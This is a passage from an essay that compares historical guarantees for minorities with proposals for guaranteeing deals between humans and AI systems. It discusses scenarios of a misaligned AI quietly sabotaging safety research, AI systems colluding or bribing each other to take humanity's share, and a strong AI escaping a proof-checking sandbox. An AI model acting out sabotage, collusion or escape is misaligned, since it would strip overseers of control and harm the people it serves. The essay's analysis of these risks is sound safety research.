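| European Court of Human Rights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Mostly held |
| Minorities in states joining the EU, 1993–2004 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Mostly held |
| Åland, from 1921 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Held |
| South Tyrol, from 1969 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Held |

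The gain column shows the clearest pattern. In all six cases that held or mostly held, the bound state kept gaining something by complying, and in all nine failures it did not. Germany was concerned about Germans in Poland, Latvia wanted to join the EU, and Italy wanted a quiet border. Judith Kelley's comparison of four eastern European countries also supports this pattern. But hindsight is most likely to distort this column, because a state that has kept a promise always seems afterwards to have had a reason to.

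There is also good evidence that the guarantor's stake matters. None of the four guarantors without one achieved more than partial success, and the alliance research finds that strategic interest makes allies more reliable. But guarantors with a high stake failed in five of seven cases, counting the partial success in Western Thrace as a failure. Several of these guarantors were too weak, and Turkey had its own aims in Cyprus.

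It also seems important that the guarantor has no competing aims, since no guarantee held fully where the guarantor wanted something that conflicted with its promise. Jenne's work on kin states supports this, as does the difference between Sweden in Åland and Germany in the Sudetenland. This condition is hard to separate from the guarantor's stake in the minority, because the outsiders who care most about a minority often want its territory.

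A guarantor's strength matters differently for states and for minorities. Britain and France could not protect Poland from Germany in 1939, however much they wanted to. But strong guarantors did nothing useful for Romania's Jews or the Assyrians, while Austria, which could not have coerced Italy, did a great deal for South Tyrol. A government may gain so little from breaking a commitment, such as one about a minority's schools, that even a weak guarantor can deter it.

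Obvious breaches, such as those at Simele and in Crimea, did not make guarantors act. Clear terms probably help more by making it harder for a government to evade its promise quietly, as Romania did, and by letting an outsider check what has been done, as Austria could with the Package.

The evidence for the other two conditions is weaker. Of the minorities in the table, only those in Upper Silesia had a resident official with real authority to investigate, and reciprocity between Germany and Poland was also at work there. Fortna's findings make it more likely that his presence helped, but they come from ceasefires between armies. Direct access helped the weaker party most in Upper Silesia and Strasbourg, where an independent official or court had to deal with the complaint. Istanbul's Greeks could always complain to Athens, but Athens had no means of helping them.

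## Who could guarantee an agreement between humanity and AI

Today people are the stronger party in any agreement with an AI system. The company that built the system owns it, controls what it sees, and can retrain it or shut it down. A promise to the system therefore needs someone who can enforce it against people. If AI systems became far more capable than humans, people would be the weaker party and would need someone who could enforce the AI systems' promises. Proposals for guaranteeing promises to current AI systems can build on existing law, and researchers can test them on those systems. Most writing about far more capable AI is speculation, because nobody has built such systems.

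### Why anyone would make a promise to an AI system

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagine an AI company in March 2028. One of its AI systems writes nearly all of the company's software. The system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It knows it is too weak to seize power, so it mostly does its work but quietly sabotages research that might expose it. The company never finds out, and in December it deploys a stronger system, also misaligned, which eventually takes over.

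A deal with the first system might have prevented this. The company could have offered it a payment, such as computing time or a donation to a cause it favoured, to reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and report the security flaws it had found. The system would have had little to lose, because a successor with different goals was probably about to replace it. The system need not be conscious for this to work. Alexa Pan of Redwood says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that it only has to act as if it can make deals.

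But the system has good reason to doubt the offer. People routinely lie to AI systems in tests, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out, and developers have extensive control over what the systems see and believe. A company could also learn what it wanted from a negotiation and then leave the system with no memory of the exchange.

Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025) illustrates how much such doubts can reduce the value of an offer. Suppose people sincerely offer AI systems half of all future resources, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that people will keep the promise. The systems may halve the offer's value again because they cannot trust the evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5 per cent of the total (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). That might dissuade systems with a 10 per cent chance of taking everything from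 trying, but not systems with a 20 per cent chance.

Finnveden hesitates to give up so much for so little. He is more optimistic if the AI systems have different goals, because a system that helps another to take over may get nothing from the winner. People then compete with other AI systems for its help, and neither can easily make it a believable promise. He also roughly estimates that if an AI company promised 10 per cent of its equity for such payments, the risk of an AI takeover might fall by about a hundredth, for example from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

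### A foundation that holds the money

Redwood Research proposes a foundation, separate from the AI company, whose trustees would represent the AI systems' interests. For each deal, the company would donate money earmarked for one system. The foundation would hold most of it in escrow until someone could check whether the system had kept its side of the deal. That might take years, since the check could depend on better tools for reading the system's motives from stored records. The system would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company.

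Money that has already left the company is worth more than a promise to pay. In 1880 the German railway shareholders had a claim on Romanian tobacco revenue, whereas Romania's Jews had only assurances. But an AI system is not a legal person and cannot sue trustees who betray it. The law would have to let someone else sue on its behalf, and a government could still change the law or seize the money. Stastny and his colleagues accept that the legal arrangements might be hard, and they would also choose trustees who care about the task.

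The foundation does fairly well on the conditions that mattered for minorities. Carefully chosen trustees would have a stake in the outcome, and they would need little strength because they would already hold the money. The company would keep benefiting from complying as long as it wanted later AI systems to believe its offers. The weak point is access, because an AI system can reach the trustees only through channels the company controls, much as Åland's assembly could appeal to the League only through the Finnish government. Trustees could protect the system better if they had the right to question it directly and to keep a copy of it.

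An AI system takes its biggest risk before any deal exists, when it admits to being misaligned in order to start negotiating. Finnveden suggests a general commitment to compensate any system that helps in good faith, paying it enough that it would not regret helping. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, he adds that people who think it is wrong to deceive AI systems could be part of a coalition for keeping such commitments.

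*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding much of the problem by focusing on deals that people can verifiably complete soon. A system that is paid the same week hardly needs a guarantor. However, Finnveden notes that systems that care mainly about the near future pose less risk of a takeover anyway, so quick payments may work best on the least dangerous systems.

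### Courts and property rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations do. They argue that under present law, a company has a strong incentive to shut down or reprogram a misaligned system, and a capable system has one to strike first. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

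Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would not prevent conflict between humans and AI systems, because people would lose by honouring it and might withdraw it as the systems grew more capable. A contract benefits both sides. For example, people might trade computing power for a cancer cure, and a court could enforce the bargain. But no court could enforce a promise between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because after a breach the injured side would no longer exist to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore want courts to guarantee billions of small deals, and expect the value of future deals to keep the peace.

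Like Fearon, they also rely on war being destructive. In their example, fighting would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and leave each side an expected 40 per cent, so both would prefer any division that gave each side more than 40 per cent.

The value of future deals depends on people still having something to offer AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI systems did every job better. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI system that is short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines, because human workers don't use up chips. If it is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy to live and the system could use that energy more productively.

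In the historical cases, success was most clearly linked to a continuing gain for the side that made the promise. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is designed to create such a gain, but that gain would disappear once AI systems could defeat people easily and no longer benefited from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would then make no difference. Owning property could even help a system reach that point, so they would forbid it to buy weapons or improve itself without human oversight, and would give it no right to copy itself.

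### States and international bodies

Governments could enforce a promise to humanity by threatening to punish a breach. Salib and Goldstein discuss a global "kill switch" for dangerous AI systems and point out that even an unreliable one would deter them. They also suggest a device that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems much more than people. Several governments could operate such devices together and inspect each other's.

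States have a very large stake in the outcome, but they are not really outsiders. An AI system that could overpower humanity could also overpower its governments, so states could offer little protection when people most needed it. Even before that point, governments might come to depend on AI systems for their economies and armies and hesitate to confront them, as Britain hesitated to confront Iraq in 1933. An international body would have the same weakness unless it controlled something the AI systems could not replace.

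States would have more influence earlier, while they could still refuse to let an AI system become more powerful until it had made a deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race to build smarter-than-human AI, argue against such deals in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that once the system is strong, it will have no reason to keep its side of the deal, and they compare such deals to the treaties with Native Americans that European settlers broke.

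They also argue that a sincere promise would not help, because people could not tell it from a false one. They compare the problem to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is above 80 per cent, and a clever dealer who recognizes an ignorant customer will offer a broken one. A young AI system might also be honestly mistaken about what it will want once it becomes far more intelligent.

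Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident about how minds that nobody has built would behave, but their argument does not depend on every AI system being treacherous. The powers faced a similar problem in 1880, when they had to judge Romania's assurances before recognizing the country.

### The price of looking away

A guarantor as strong as the AI system that made the promise would probably have to be another AI system. Suppose AI system A controls 60 per cent of the world's resources, AI system B controls 30 per cent, and A has promised to leave people the remaining 10. B guarantees the promise and is strong enough to stop A from breaking it. A then proposes that the two systems take the human share and split it equally.

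If B accepts, it will have 35 instead of 30. But it may also become less safe, because A will have grown stronger and shown that it breaks promises. Let q be the chance that A later takes everything B has, and assume that B is safe as long as it refuses. Accepting is then worth

35 × (1 − q)

to B, compared with 30 for refusing. B refuses if q is greater than 5/35, or about 14 per cent. At 10 per cent, accepting is worth 31.5 and B sells out. At 20 per cent it is worth only 28 and B protects the humans, even if it cares nothing for them.

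If A raises its offer to nearly the whole 10, B refuses only if q is above about 25 per cent. People could pay B for its protection, but their payments and A's bribe would come out of the same 10, so to be sure of outbidding A they would have to give B almost everything they wanted to protect. If B has to fight A to enforce the promise, refusing is worth less to B, so q has to be higher for B to refuse.

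B would refuse at any value of q if it cared enough about people. But developers who knew how to build such a system could have built A the same way, and people would then need a guarantor much less.

More guarantors help if each may act alone. Suppose five AI systems, each with resources worth 30, guarantee the same human share of 10. A has to bribe all five. If A offers them half the share, each gets 1 and refuses if q is above 1/31, or about 3 per cent. But if all five must agree before any of them acts, A has to bribe only one. A balance of power among AI systems would therefore protect people best if there were many strong systems, each with a lot to lose and the right to act alone. It would protect people much less if the systems could easily agree among themselves.

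### A law that AI systems need for themselves

The size of q depends on whether taking from humans makes AI systems' own property less secure. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people would be safe in that case. In *Prefer law to values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), he compares a future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly need a country that will respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they own.

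In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why AI systems might want to protect humans' property themselves. The other American states could easily seize the property of Alaska, which he values at about $1 trillion. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop investing. AI systems that owned property and traded with each other would have the same reason to leave humans alone. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one works even if nobody wants to hire humans.

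Assadi sees three ways it could fail:

1. One AI system becomes so strong that it needs no cooperation from anyone.
2. AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights.
3. They respect property rights only for AI systems.

He thinks a sudden leap by one system is unlikely. In a version last edited in January 2026, he put the chance that AI software would improve itself explosively at 5 to 10 per cent. If development is slower, AI systems will become part of the human economy and depend on its rules.

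Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two dangers are quite likely. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they argue that AI systems could respect each other's property and still take everything from humans. Nobody who sees a farmer collecting a hen's eggs concludes that he will rob his neighbours. AI systems might also inspect each other's minds, or together build another system that they all trusted to enforce their agreements. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. In the example of A and B, A could prove to B that it would never attack B, which would bring q close to zero, and B would take the bribe.

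Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. He also doubts that the strong gain much by robbing the weak. When President Andrew Jackson's administration broke treaties with the Cherokees, other tribes became less willing to believe American offers, which made later wars costlier. But he accepts that the British colonists who destroyed Tasmania's native population may have profited from it. Those colonists were far stronger than the people they met and shared no legal system with them.

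According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an AI system might rob a human if the value of the property, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the human could produce with it. Under Hanson's proposal, that cost would have to include the damage to the AI systems' own legal order.

His proposal does well on continuing gain, since AI systems would benefit from secure property every day. It does less well at making a breach clear. Romania accepted equal rights for all religions and then declared that its Jews were foreigners. Similarly, AI systems could keep a strict law of property but decide that humans were not owners. People would be safer if their property were so mixed up with that of AI systems, through shared companies and loans, that nobody could take one without damaging the other. We can only guess how strong this protection would be.

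### Contracts that a machine checks

A technical device might prevent breaches, so that no guarantor would have to punish them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes one for the AI agents that already make bookings and payments. The agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if it fails.

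In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit up to €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send a passport only to the consulate. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent then receives emailed instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it once the agent proves that the family has its bookings and visa, and the family cannot stop the payment.

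Ciliberto and his colleagues prove that the agent cannot break the contract, whatever its motives. The two sides have to trust only the proof checker, the Airlock's software (which anyone can examine), and the descriptions of what the tools do. This could help with promises to AI systems today, because a company could not withhold a payment that a system had earned if the Airlock held the money. Unlike most human guarantors, the Airlock would be present for every action and have no aims of its own.

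A far stronger AI system would be much harder to bind. It would have to stay inside the Airlock, but it might take over the machine the Airlock runs on or persuade someone to let it act by other means. People would also have to write down exactly what it owed them. A good future for humanity is harder to define in a formal language than a spending limit, and Ciliberto and his colleagues say that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms. Yudkowsky and Soares add that no known theorem is both provable about an AI system acting in an unpredictable world and strong enough to imply that the system will be good for everyone.

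Other measures would only make a breach visible. Salib and Goldstein would require AI systems to log how they use computing power and to share copies of themselves with regulators. These logs and copies would help while people could still respond, but after that they would mainly reveal a breach that nobody could reverse.

### Civilizations beyond Earth

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that powerful beings elsewhere, which he calls the cosmic host, may already have norms that a new superintelligence should respect. They could include advanced civilizations, other superintelligences or the makers of a simulation in which humans live. They are the only candidates that might be stronger than any AI on Earth, though Bostrom does not propose them as guarantors of a treaty between humans and AI.

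The host could have an effect even if it did not exist. A government obeys a guarantor that it expects to act, and an AI system might too. In the earlier example, A has 60 and would have 70 if it took the whole human share. A would refrain if it saw more than a one-in-seven chance that the host would punish it by taking everything.

A would need a reason to put the chance that high, however, and there is no evidence that a host exists, watches Earth or has ever punished anyone. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris mention that an AI system might think it was in a simulation run by a superintelligence, but they expect the system would have no idea what to do about that. They also suggest that people may have a reason to keep their own promises to AI systems, because distant civilizations might not want to cooperate with a species that breaks its word. This is speculative too, since those civilizations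 would somehow have to predict how humans behave.

Nobody knows the host's stake in humanity or its other aims, and people have no way to ask it for help. It might even side with the AI system. Bostrom warns that it may be unwise to insist that human norms prevail at all costs.
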